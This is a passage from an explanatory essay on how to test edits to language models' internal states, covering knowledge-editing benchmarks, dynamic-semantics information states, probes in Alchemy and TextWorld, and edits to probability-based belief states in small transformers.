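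Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A researcher asked for its effect can report the whole range of effects, assume probabilities for HDL and LDL, or answer "can't tell". Giving a single value without a warning would be misleading. A randomised trial would produce such a value, because researchers could not tell from its data that the result depended on the treatment used.

"Compatriots" is a summary fact too, since it depends on two nationalities and there are several ways to make it true. The same problem would arise in Othello if a researcher tried to change the number of black discs without choosing which disc to flip. Ordinary prose is full of summary facts. Suppose a story says that Ben's trip to town went badly because he got no cash and was caught in the rain. A researcher who changes "badly" to "well" might mean that he got the cash, or that he met an old friend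 while sheltering. The sentence "He paid Anna back that evening" fits the first version much better than the second.

An ambiguous manipulation can still have a definite effect on some outcomes. In another version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so it is 0.3 however the doctor brings the total to medium. The risk of a different disease, which depends only on HDL, could still be 0.9 or 0.2. Likewise, setting the sentiment neuron to positive doesn't determine whether a reviewer praises the price or the delivery, but this didn't matter to readers who judged only the tone.

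### Benchmarks with fixed answers

Benchmarks for model editing avoid these questions by fixing the correct answers in advance. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) describes the three original measures. The edited model should give the new answer to the original prompt (reliability) and to rewordings of it (generalizability), and keep its previous answers to unrelated prompts (locality). Newer benchmarks also test the consequences of an edit. MQuAKE, for example, includes questions that combine an edited fact with other facts.

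*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of the format. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, the tallest building should now be in France. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the tallest building should now be in Spain. The second answer assumes that the Burj Khalifa would have been just as tall in Spain, which the edit doesn't specify.

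Another benchmark, RippleEdits, includes a measure that checks whether facts involving "independent relations" stay the same after an edit, as *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) explains. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives an example in which the musician Prince gets a new sibling. The profession of Prince's sibling should then become the new sibling's profession, but Prince's mother should not change. Siblings normally share a parent, though, so if the new sibling is a real person from another family, either Prince's parents or the sibling's must change. A model that gave Prince the sibling's parents could be consistent and still fail the test.

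*K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) takes the consequences of an edit from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. In one example, Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as British prime minister. The graph links Sunak to his wife, Akshata Murty, so she is now the prime minister's wife. *K-Edit* then edits the model with such consequences as well as the original fact. The graph works like a closed domain with a simple update rule, which changes one link and keeps the rest. This rule is only a convention, and it can leave outdated facts in place. If the graph also lists 10 Downing Street as Johnson's address, that address will remain after he loses the job.

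Scoring edits against fixed answers is still standard. *EngramEdit* (October 2026) uses 3,000 cases with questions that combine two to four facts, and accepts only the answer implied by the revised facts or a listed alias. For ZsRE, a set of factual questions, it takes the first reference answer as the target. Some benchmark reference answers are doubtful even before an edit. Hase and colleagues mention that CounterFact, another common benchmark, gives "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, although a Google search listed 13.

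Scoring rules can also rest on assumptions about the edited world. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts an edit as successful only if the model's output of up to 50 tokens includes the new answer and omits the old one. This rule catches models that give the new answer and then return to the old one. It would also reject "The Space Needle, which once stood in Seattle, is now in London", although that sentence is correct if somebody moved the tower.

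A pass therefore shows that the model's answers agree with the benchmark creators' version of the edited world. It may not show that the model has learned the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests this by negating either the edit or the question. If an edit places a landmark in London, for instance, a researcher can ask where the landmark is not. Many answers are correct, but "London" is wrong, so a model that had learned the fact should rarely give it. The paper concludes that most of the apparent success of editing methods comes from shortcuts that steer the model towards the new answer, whatever the question means.

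In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues try to supply the missing context instead, by having a language model write a short news article for each edit. The article must present the new answer as current and the old one as obsolete, and give an invented but plausible reason for the change. In one example, the Eiffel Tower is dismantled and moved to Rome under a diplomatic agreement.

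Li and colleagues then measured how often models stated the new answer, denied it, and failed to return to it. In their most extreme test, they left the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct unedited and started its reply with the new answer. The model contradicted that answer in 95.6 percent of cases, but in only 6.6 percent when the prompt included the article. They take the higher figure as evidence that isolated facts conflict with the rest of a model's knowledge. But because this model was unedited, it may just have been correcting a false statement.

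The fall to 6.6 percent suggests that context helps a model accept an edit, but the article also specifies one of several possible worlds. A story in which Gustave Eiffel built the tower in Rome in 1889 would support the same new fact but imply a different answer about what stood in Paris in 1950. The researchers also trained models on the articles and asked them why the new facts were true. On MQuAKE's invented facts, the models gave the intended reason for 66 to 87 percent of successful edits. The researchers could check these answers because the articles had supplied the reasons.

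### An artificial world with exact probabilities

Hase and colleagues built a world in which they could calculate how much each belief should change. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a large knowledge graph, and generated a corpus of 204 million tokens. The corpus included simple sentences, such as "Arthur Green occupation architect", and sentences containing "and", "or", "not", "true" or "false". The simple sentences were noisy. Each subject and relation had ten of them, and at least six gave the most probable answer.

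The researchers also specified which facts depend on which, by pairing the ten relations in the corpus so that one relation in each pair affects the other. For example, where people studied affects their occupation, and where they were born affects their citizenship. The researchers then trained a small network, with 83 million parameters, from scratch on this corpus, and it memorised more than 90 percent of the facts.

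The correct probabilities came from a Bayesian model, which starts with prior probabilities and updates them on evidence. If $n_o$ is the number of sentences that give answer $o$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$, then

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}.$$

Suppose there are five possible schools, and the corpus names one of them six times for a certain person and another four times. The school with six mentions has a probability of 7/15, or about 0.47. An edit counts as extra evidence, worth either 1,000 sentences or just enough to bring the new answer to at least 0.95. If the edit adds 1,000 sentences for a school that had none, its probability becomes 1,001/1,015, or about 0.99. The probabilities for the person's occupation then follow from those for the school:

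$$p(\text{occupation} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person}).$$

The researchers prepared 5,000 test cases and edited the network by briefly training a small set of added weights. In one case, they changed the place where Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. In this artificial world, that edit should change her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The network learned the new university but did not change her occupation.

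In the table, accuracy is the percentage of cases where the network's answer matched the Bayesian model's, and error is the average difference between their probabilities.

| Fact tested | Accuracy before edit | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits: the edited fact | 96 | 100 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| All edits: another fact about the same subject | 93 | 76 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
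| Edits that should change a dependent fact: the edited fact | 90 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Edits that should change a dependent fact: the dependent fact | 97 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The edits hardly changed the network's answers about other subjects. But when an edit should have changed a dependent fact, the network gave the correct new answer only 1 percent of the time. Its answers also became less logically consistent, with the measured inconsistency between a sentence and the claim that the sentence is true rising from 0.40 to 0.52.

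The test had exact answers because the researchers had specified how its artificial world works. In their formula, the probabilities for a person's occupation depend only on the person's school. Sentences that call Coates a Hollywood producer are therefore evidence about people from the school she had before the edit, but not about her in particular. This is correct for the artificial corpus, where each sentence about an occupation is a fresh draw from the school's probabilities. In ordinary text, an occupation is usually a lasting fact about a person. If several reports called Coates a producer, learning that they had named the wrong university would be a poor reason to decide that she was a politician. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible and that researchers would have to choose between them.

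The 1 percent figure comes from a 2024 test of a single editing method on a very small network, so it is weak evidence about current models. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits to a larger model might generalise better. There doesn't seem to have been a direct follow-up. In the closest later work, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), Kim, Kim and Thorne did not edit language models but gave them evidence of varying reliability and measured their confidence. The models responded to true evidence largely as Bayesian theory requires, but departed from it with other kinds of evidence.

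### Is it enough to check the clear consequences?

One could reply that a test doesn't have to settle everything an edit leaves open. After the edit about compatriots, a researcher could ask whether Obama and Trudeau have the same nationality without asking what it is. The test would then cover only outcomes that are the same in every version of the edited world, such as the risk of heart disease if that risk depends only on total cholesterol.

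Such a test can reveal real failures. If a model answers that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest building and that the tower is in France, it should also answer that the tallest building is in France. In tests of this kind of inference by He and colleagues, GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, was given one of their edits. It then correctly answered 92.5 percent of reworded questions about the edited fact and 90.8 percent of questions about the fact to combine with it, but only 28.3 percent of questions that required combining the two. Different assumptions about the edited world can't explain such a large gap, but poor reasoning might explain part of it, because Markowitz and colleagues report that GPT-J answered only 43.4 percent of MQuAKE's combined questions correctly before any edit.

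More recent editing methods also do well when a question rephrases the edit but badly when it requires an inference. *SUIT* (2025) reports that its own method and an earlier one, AlphaEdit, both scored 1.00 on 100 RippleEdits edits when the question used another name for the subject. When the answer followed from the edit by a logical rule, SUIT's method scored 0.26 and AlphaEdit 0.21. Both scored zero when the question identified the subject indirectly, as in "the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records". Testing only the clear consequences of an edit is therefore demanding enough to expose weak edits.

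But researchers may not recognise which consequences are clear. For example, an edit that gives Prince a new sibling could also change who his mother is, depending on who the sibling's parents are, even though his mother seems like a safe choice for a fact that should stay the same.

This approach also excludes any claim that an edit makes more or less likely but doesn't settle. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered species. If a model learns that the species is a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. If half of them say 10 percent and half say 60 percent, the average of 35 percent represents nobody's view. Yet a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and many of those probabilities depend on consequences of this kind. In the artificial world, the edited network missed these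 consequences, even though it scored 100 percent on the edited fact itself.

In the example of Anna and Ben, an open bank has few clear consequences. If the edit says that the bank was open when Ben arrived, then he did not find it closed. A model could pass a check for this whether it then treats Anna as a liar, as mistaken, or as someone who was right when she spoke. The next sentence might depend on which of these it chooses, because Ben could come home to accuse her or to tell her that the bank had opened after all.

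## Can a test edit a set of possible situations in place of one?

An edit that makes the bank open is compatible with several versions of the story, and a researcher who needs a single world state has to pick one. The alternative is to keep them all. Linguists have worked this way since the early 1980s, when Hans Kamp and Irene Heim developed theories in which each sentence of a text changes the listener's information. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof later built a logic on the same idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) describes the common approach, which treats this change as the meaning of the sentence.

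An information state represents that information as the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. The encyclopedia's example has three unnamed facts, which we can fill in as "it was raining", "the bank was closed" and "Anna believed that the bank was closed". Before the text begins, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. "It was a dry day" leaves four. "If Anna believed that the bank was closed, it was" removes the situation where she believed this but the bank was open, which leaves three. A set with one member represents full knowledge of the listed facts. An empty set means that the text contradicts itself, as the Holmes stories do about Watson's wound.

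In an information state $I$ with at least one member, every proposition $\varphi$ has one of three values:

$$I(\varphi) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } \varphi \text{ holds in every situation in } I \\ \text{false} & \text{if } \varphi \text{ holds in no situation in } I \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The 192 states that fit the passage about Anna and Ben form a set of possible situations. "Somebody went" is true in all of them. "The bank was closed" is true in 96 of them, so its value is unknown. "Ben went" is also unknown, because "he" could be another man. The hour is unknown whether the passage comes from a diary or a grammar lesson, so a researcher no longer has to distinguish underdetermined facts from undefined ones.

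### Beakers and text adventures

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether language models encode information states. They used BART and T5, two small models that each have an encoder, which turns a text into activations, and a decoder, which uses those activations to write a continuation. They trained both models further on texts from two domains.

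In Alchemy, each text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. A reader can work out what each beaker contains at every step, so the information state always has exactly one member. In TextWorld, a text adventure, the player explores rooms and handles objects. A player who hasn't tried an old key in a door can't tell whether it fits, so some propositions are unknown.

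To check a proposition such as "the chest is open", the probe averages the activations for that sentence and, separately, the activations for all mentions of the chest in the game. A simple classifier combines the two averages and labels the proposition true, false or unknown. For Alchemy, where nothing is unknown, the probe outputs the most likely contents of each beaker instead.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probe got everything right about the whole state or about a single item (a beaker, an object or a pair of objects).

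| Source of the answer | Alchemy, whole state | Alchemy, one item | TextWorld, whole state | TextWorld, one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 7.6 | 75.0 | 48.7 | 95.2 |
| Probe on T5 | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
| Guessing the most common state | 0.0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

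The Alchemy figures for single beakers are less impressive than they look. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) reports that 62.7 percent of the beakers still had their original contents. Another 24.9 percent had started with liquid and were now empty, which a single instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" often reveals. On the remaining 12.4 percent, the probe was right only 3.1 percent of the time. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) also contradicted the original results, using a model's predictions instead of a probe.

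A linear probe may have been too simple for this task. When Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder to write out the state from the same kind of activations, it got 53.5 percent of whole Alchemy states right, compared with none when the activations came from an untrained encoder. But a decoder can do much more computation than a linear probe, so this doesn't show that the encoder had already worked out the states.

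The TextWorld results have a different problem, which is how propositions were labelled "unknown". The simulator records every fact about the game world but not which facts a player could know, so the researchers trained another BART model to list the facts from a transcript, and labelled a proposition unknown if that model wasn't confident about it. Their example is a player who starts in the bedroom and can't see that the refrigerator is in the kitchen, but might guess it after many similar games. By the definition above, a proposition that holds in 95 of 100 possible situations is unknown, but a confident labeller would label it true. The probe's "unknown" label therefore partly reflects how hard a proposition is to guess from other games.

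### Splicing two encodings

Li and colleagues also ran an intervention test in Alchemy. They wrote two texts with the same opening description, then added an instruction that emptied beaker 1 to the first text and one that emptied beaker 2 to the second. They encoded both texts and replaced the first text's activations for the description of beaker 2 with those from the second. No text had produced this combination, but it should represent a state in which both beakers are empty. The decoder should then not generate any instruction to drain, pour from or mix either beaker.

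The next table shows the percentage of generated instructions that were consistent with each fact.

| Encoding | Model | Both beakers empty | Beaker 1 empty | Beaker 2 empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | BART | 20.4 | 96.2 | 21.6 |
| First text | T5 | 37.9 | 93.0 | 40.8 |
| Second text | BART | 16.1 | 24.1 | 87.7 |
| Second text | T5 | 29.1 | 37.9 | 87.2 |
| Spliced | BART | 57.7 | 86.7 | 64.8 |
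| Spliced | T5 | 75.4 | 86.8 | 84.5 |

Even without a splice, the models' continuations sometimes used a beaker that the text had just emptied, so 100 percent isn't a realistic standard. If mistakes about the two beakers were independent and as frequent as in the original texts, T5 would score about 81 percent for both beakers together and BART about 84 percent. Compared with those figures, the edit worked well in T5 but only partly in BART.

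The test was well posed, but it didn't edit an unknown fact. The information state in Alchemy has only one member before and after the splice, so the edit replaces one complete state with another, as in Othello. The researchers also used artificially generated instructions, on which they had trained the models, so that a program could check the output. They probed unknown facts in TextWorld but never edited them.

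The splice also depends on the encoders in BART and T5 processing the whole text at once, which allows the activations for a beaker's description to reflect a later instruction. Most current language models process text from left to right. In such a model, the splice would change nothing, because the two texts differ only after the description and the activations for it would be identical.

A left-to-right model may not keep a complete state that a researcher could edit. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then describe objects being added, removed and moved. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word of the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the". For objects mentioned in the text, these probes predicted whether an object was in the box named in the sentence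 with almost 90 percent accuracy, where chance is about 50. Probes trained to predict which box each object was in stayed below 30 percent, where chance is about 12.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers information about a box only once it is clear which box matters. They also found that it handles removal by suppressing the removed object everywhere, which leads to mistakes. The linear probe's failure suggests that researchers may find one fact to edit instead of the whole information state they hoped for, though it doesn't prove that the rest of the state is missing.

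### What would an edit of an unknown fact require?

Suppose a researcher does find a suitable place to make the edit, and wants to change an unknown proposition $\varphi$ to true. The target is then easy to define, because the situations where $\varphi$ is true are already in the set:

$$I' = \{\, s \in I : \varphi \text{ holds in } s \,\}.$$

If the edit makes the bank open, 96 of the 192 situations remain. The researcher doesn't have to decide whether Anna lied or was mistaken, since the set can include both. The edit should have the same effect as adding the sentence "The bank was open" to the text.

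The rule works only for facts that the text leaves open. If the text has established that the bank was closed, the bank is open in none of the situations in the set, so the rule returns an empty set. The researcher then has to add situations from outside the set, and must again decide which ones are closest. Changing a known fact to unknown also requires adding situations, so it has the same problem.

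The edit must also target the set itself. A list that labels each fact as true, false or unknown isn't enough, as the rain example shows. On a dry day, "the bank was closed" and "Anna believed that the bank was closed" are both unknown. Adding the sentence "If Anna believed that the bank was closed, it was" leaves both unknown, although it rules out the situation in which Anna believed the bank was closed and it was open. If an edit then makes it true that Anna believed the bank was closed, the bank must have been closed. Without the added sentence, we still can't tell after the same edit. The two information states therefore have the same labels but require different outputs.

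Li, Nye and Andreas's probe reads one label per proposition, so it can't distinguish these cases. The same limit applies to Kleene's logic of true, false and unknown, which the network in *THEIA* (2026) learned to compute. In that logic, "the bank was open or it was not" is unknown if "the bank was open" is unknown. But an information state makes the sentence true, because it holds in every situation.

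Once the target is a set, the continuation rule has to work for a set too. Let $C(s)$ be the outputs allowed in situation $s$. An output is right if $C(s)$ contains it for every $s$ in $I'$, and wrong if $C(s)$ contains it for none. If $C(s)$ contains it for only some, it doesn't count toward the score.

For example, suppose a text doesn't specify how much liquid is in beaker 2, which can hold up to 4 units, and an edit makes the beaker "not empty". The target contains four situations, in which the beaker holds 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. An instruction is allowed if the beaker holds at least as much liquid as the instruction removes. The last column shows the scores for a target that is a complete state with 3 units.

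| Next instruction for beaker 2 | Situations that allow it | Score for "not empty" | Score for "3 units" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain 1 unit | 4 of 4 | Right | Right |
| Drain 2 units | 3 of 4 | Ignored | Right |
| Drain 3 units | 2 of 4 | Ignored | Right |
| Drain 4 units | 1 of 4 | Ignored | Wrong |
| Drain 5 units | 0 of 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

The target is definite in both cases, but the set settles only two of the five instructions. A network that behaves as if the beaker held exactly 1 unit would pass, and so would one that behaves as if it held 4. The test therefore can't show whether the network represents all four possibilities or has guessed one of them. (Telling these apart would require probabilities for the situations.)

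A network could also pass if the edit didn't change its output. Any output allowed in every situation in $I$ is also allowed in every situation in the smaller set $I'$, so this kind of edit never turns a right output into a wrong one. It only affects how we score outputs that weren't scored before. If the network had treated beaker 2 as not empty from the start, its output would already fit the edit.

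The researcher can solve this problem by making opposite edits to the same text, one to "empty" and one to "not empty". "Drain 1 unit" is wrong after the first edit and right after the second, so a network that treats the instruction the same way both times will be wrong in one of the two cases.

For the passage about Anna and Ben, most of what a novelist might write next would not affect the score. After an edit that makes the bank open, "The clerk at the counter greeted him" fits only the 48 of the 96 situations where the bank is a business, so it counts neither for nor against the network. "The bank had been closed all day" would count against the network because it is wrong in all 96.

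Scoring against a single hidden state can be unfair. In a later paper, *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2022) used TextWorld's simulator to check the actions that a model generated. They note that the simulator rejects some actions that fit everything the player knows, because they contradict a fact the player has not discovered. For example, a model might try to take an apple from a chest that turns out to be empty. A score based on all admissible situations wouldn't count that as a mistake.

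Nobody seems to have run an experiment on ordinary prose that edits an unknown fact and scores the output this way. The closest work is by Prakash and colleagues, who told their model to answer "unknown" when a character had no belief about a drink. They changed which characters could see each other. They also asked about a character who wasn't in the story, then copied in activations from a story that included the character. The expected answer changed from "unknown" to a drink such as beer. Because this edit went from unknown to known, its target was easy to define. But the model can find the new answer in the text, since the story names the drink and only the character lacks the information. A text that leaves open whether a bank is closed may contain no such answer.

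*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a third value, but with a different meaning. It tests probes on statements labelled true, false or neither. "Neither" means that what the model learned in training doesn't give enough support to the statement or its negation, regardless of what the input text leaves open.

### Who lists the situations?

A set of possible situations is definite only if someone has chosen the propositions that each situation makes true or false and decided which combinations are possible. TextWorld's simulator supplies the propositions in advance. For a novel, a researcher would have to write them, and just 20 propositions allow up to 1,048,576 situations. A computer can handle that many, but it can't determine which 20 propositions the researcher should use.

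The strength of the test also depends on which situations count as possible. If every consistent situation counts, very little holds in all of them, just as Lewis's strictest rule for fiction leaves open how many nostrils Holmes has. A bank could be open but have no staff, no money and no floor. Excluding such situations lets the researcher mark more outputs right or wrong, but those verdicts depend on the researcher's assumptions as well as on the text.

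Dynamic semantics can describe how "the bank was closed" reduces a set of possible situations, but only after someone has specified which situations count as ones where the bank was closed. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logic of Groenendijk and Stokhof takes the meaning of a word like "horse" as given.

The list must also be able to grow. In the encyclopedia's example "Mary met a student yesterday. He needed help", the first sentence introduces a new person, who could be any student Mary might have met. The second sentence keeps only the students who needed help. Dynamic semantics handles this by adding a variable for the student, so a sentence can add to what the situations describe as well as rule some situations out. But if the next sentence about Ben introduces a night guard, a list drawn up before the edit contains no facts about the guard.

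Asking readers to keep track of everything may not work either. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that people tracked objects in stories less accurately as the situations grew more complex.

To keep the list short, Li, Nye and Andreas (2022) described a situation by the known facts about its important people and objects, rather than by its complete state. They trained BART to predict these facts as well as the next text, and measured how often its actions in TextWorld were possible. Without training on any facts, 79.4 percent of its actions were possible, compared with 78.0 percent after training on the complete state and 81.5 percent after training on facts that were both known and relevant. Each figure is uncertain by about 2 points, so these small differences only suggest that the choice of facts matters.

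A fact counted as relevant if changing it would change the probabilities of possible next sentences. In TextWorld, the researchers could approximate this test with a rule that kept the player's location, the objects within reach and the nearby exits. They also worked with short everyday stories, where so many sentences could come next that they couldn't anticipate every relevant fact. In one story, Tom packs his gloves in a suitcase and checks it in at the airport, and the next sentence is "Tom boarded the plane without his gloves."

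Li and colleagues included "Tom does not have his gloves" in the state because it helps to predict that sentence. With facts chosen this way, GPT-3 correctly judged the plausibility of 68.1 percent of the stories, compared with 62.8 percent using the dataset's own annotations and 59.3 percent using none, though they ran each version only once. Their method suits training data, where the next sentence is already available. In an intervention test, it would mean choosing the state to fit the correct output, but the test needs to derive that output from the state.

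## Can a test edit a probability distribution over states?

A set of possible situations doesn't record how likely each one is. If one reader is 99 percent sure that "bank" means a business and another thinks the odds are even, they have the same set, which contains both meanings. A language model outputs probabilities, so a test could be stricter if the researcher gave each state a probability and edited those probabilities.

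A belief state is a probability distribution over latent states, given the text so far, that is sufficient for predicting what follows. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, define what "sufficient" requires. Write $X_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ words of a text, $X_{t+1:T}$ for the rest, and $b_t$ for a summary computed from the first $t$ words. The summary is a belief state if, for every quantity $f$ that depends on the rest of the text,

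$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. For example, let $f$ be 1 if "muddy" appears in the next ten words and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is then the probability that the word appears. The equation requires that somebody who knows only $b_t$ can predict this as well as somebody who has read the whole text. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

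This definition doesn't mention the world. A complete copy of the text satisfies it, but a belief about the bank alone usually doesn't, because the writer's style also helps to predict later words.

### The probability of "muddy"

Take the unfinished sentence "Anna told Ben that the bank was". Suppose that the bank is a business with probability 0.7 and a riverbank with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the next word is "muddy" with probability 0.01 if the bank is a business and 0.2 if it is a riverbank. (I have invented all of these numbers.) The overall probability of "muddy" is the average over the two readings, weighted by the belief:

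$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.067.$$

If a researcher edits the belief to 0.2 for the business and 0.8 for the riverbank, the probability should become

$$0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.162.$$

A network that doesn't respond to the edit will stay at 0.067, and one that puts all its probability on the river will reach 0.2. The researcher can work out before running the test that both results are wrong. A test can therefore have a right answer even when the state is uncertain, as it is here for a reader who doesn't know which kind of bank is meant, because the edit target consists of two definite numbers.

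The edit also affects every later prediction. If the next word is "muddy", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the riverbank to about 0.90 without the edit and 0.99 with it. With more than two readings, the probability of a single word is not enough to check the belief, because different beliefs can give that word the same probability. The researcher would then compare the probabilities of many words.

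Probabilities also offer a way to decide what else should change. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule: change the probability of each reading, but keep the probability of everything else given that reading. For example, the edit would change how likely the bank is to be a riverbank, but not how likely the path is to be fenced off if it is one. The rule gives no answer if the riverbank reading started with zero probability, because there are then no probabilities to keep. It is also only one convention, and it requires a probability for every combination of facts.

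### Beliefs in small transformers

An edit like this is possible only if the network encodes something like a belief. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models and looked for such an encoding. One of the hidden Markov models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each state is most likely to produce its own symbol but sometimes produces one of the others.

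Suppose the process stays in its state 90 percent of the time and moves to each of the other two 5 percent of the time. After each step, it emits its current state's symbol 85 percent of the time and each of the other two symbols 7.5 percent of the time. An observer who starts out considering the three states equally likely and sees the symbol A should assign states A, B and C probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next symbol is B, these become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and each new symbol moves the point. For Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales.

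Shai and colleagues found the same fractal in the network's final activations by taking weighted sums of them. Nobody had shown the network the hidden states, and such an intricate shape is unlikely to appear by accident. Like any probe result, though, the match doesn't show whether the network uses the belief.

It also doesn't guarantee that other networks keep a complete belief in one place. Teoh and colleagues point out that learning to predict the next word doesn't require a transformer to do so, because it can use all the earlier words at every step. They therefore add a second training task, in which a small extra network predicts the next final-layer activations from the current ones and the next word. If the model learned both tasks perfectly, its final-layer activations would have to be a belief state. One could then generate the rest of the text by repeatedly predicting a word from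 the activations and updating them with that word, without going back to the earlier words. In an ordinary transformer, an edit to the current activations may leave the evidence for the old belief available at earlier positions.

### Moving the mean of a normal distribution

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, edited Llama-3.2-1B, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the curve. The correct prediction depends on two hidden quantities, the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the numbers spread.

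They collected activations for nine distributions with means from 300 to 700, each with a standard deviation of 100. Probes identified the mean with accuracy ranging from 87 percent in the earliest layer to 99 percent in the last. The activations for different means lay along a curve rather than a straight line.

The edit started with activations for a mean of 300 and aimed for a mean of 500. The usual method finds the average activations for means of 300 and 700 and moves halfway from the first to the second. This shifted the predicted mean but also made the distribution much wider than it should have been. Moving along the curve instead kept the spread much closer to 100. A third method, which built its path from the probes, kept the spread roughly right for means between 300 and 500 but not above 500.

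A test that checked only the predicted mean would have missed the problem with the straight line. Sarfati and colleagues saw it because their target was a complete distribution, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The curved path's success is less surprising than it may sound, since the curve passes through activations that lists with a mean of 500 actually produce. An edit that ends there is much like copying in activations from another text.

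The experiment also involved less uncertainty than the paper's title suggests. After seeing 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer knows the mean to within about 10. The wide curve in the output mostly reflects how much the numbers vary rather than doubt about the mean. The edit therefore replaced one fairly confident belief with another, unlike a change in probability from 0.3 to 0.8 in the riverbank example.

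The model's predictions reflected real uncertainty in a different experiment, where the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predictions became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A wider distribution can thus be a reasonable response to conflicting evidence. The researchers counted it as an error after the straight-line edit because they had decided in advance that the spread should stay the same.

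### Editing beliefs about one of two agents

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Beliefs in Feedback*. They trained small transformers on sequences produced by two artificial agents. Each agent has a hidden state, and at every step it produces a symbol that changes the odds of what the other agent does next. In the main experiment, one agent was a version of Mess3 with three hidden states, and the other had two.

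The network received the symbols but not the hidden states. Here a "belief about an agent" is an ideal observer's belief about the agent's hidden state, not one the agent holds. In the passage about Anna and Ben, it would resemble a reader's belief about whether Anna is lying, whereas the experiments on characters' beliefs concerned what Anna herself thinks.

Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent, because the observer sees every symbol that passes between the agents. The observer can therefore store two small beliefs instead of one large belief about every combination, which takes 5 numbers instead of 11 in the main experiment. Weighted sums of the network's activations recovered both beliefs almost perfectly.

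To edit one of them, the researchers took the correct belief about one agent from a second sequence and wrote it into the activations for the first, leaving the belief about the other agent alone. They then calculated the prediction $q$ that an ideal observer with this pair of beliefs would make. Their score is the share of the distance to $q$ that the edit covers:

$$\text{gap closed} = 1 - \frac{D(p_{\text{edited}} \,\|\, q)}{D(p_{\text{unedited}} \,\|\, q)}.$$

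Here $p$ is the network's output and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The edits closed about 98 percent of the gap. As Brodjian and colleagues did with Othello, the researchers left out edits that hardly changed the correct answer, which removed 22 to 30 percent of cases.

In general, no sequence leads to exactly the pair of beliefs that such an edit creates. This doesn't matter, because the calculation still gives a prediction for the pair, just as the rules of Othello give the legal moves for a board that no game can reach.

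They also made partial edits, which moved the belief an eighth of the way to its new value, then a quarter, and so on. The edits closed between 81 and 99 percent of the gap at every stage. At the halfway point, the output was at least 16 times closer to the prediction for the blended belief than to that for either the old or the new one, so the network had not simply switched between those two answers. This is the closest anyone has come to the "muddy" test, since the target was a particular degree of belief and the output had to match it.

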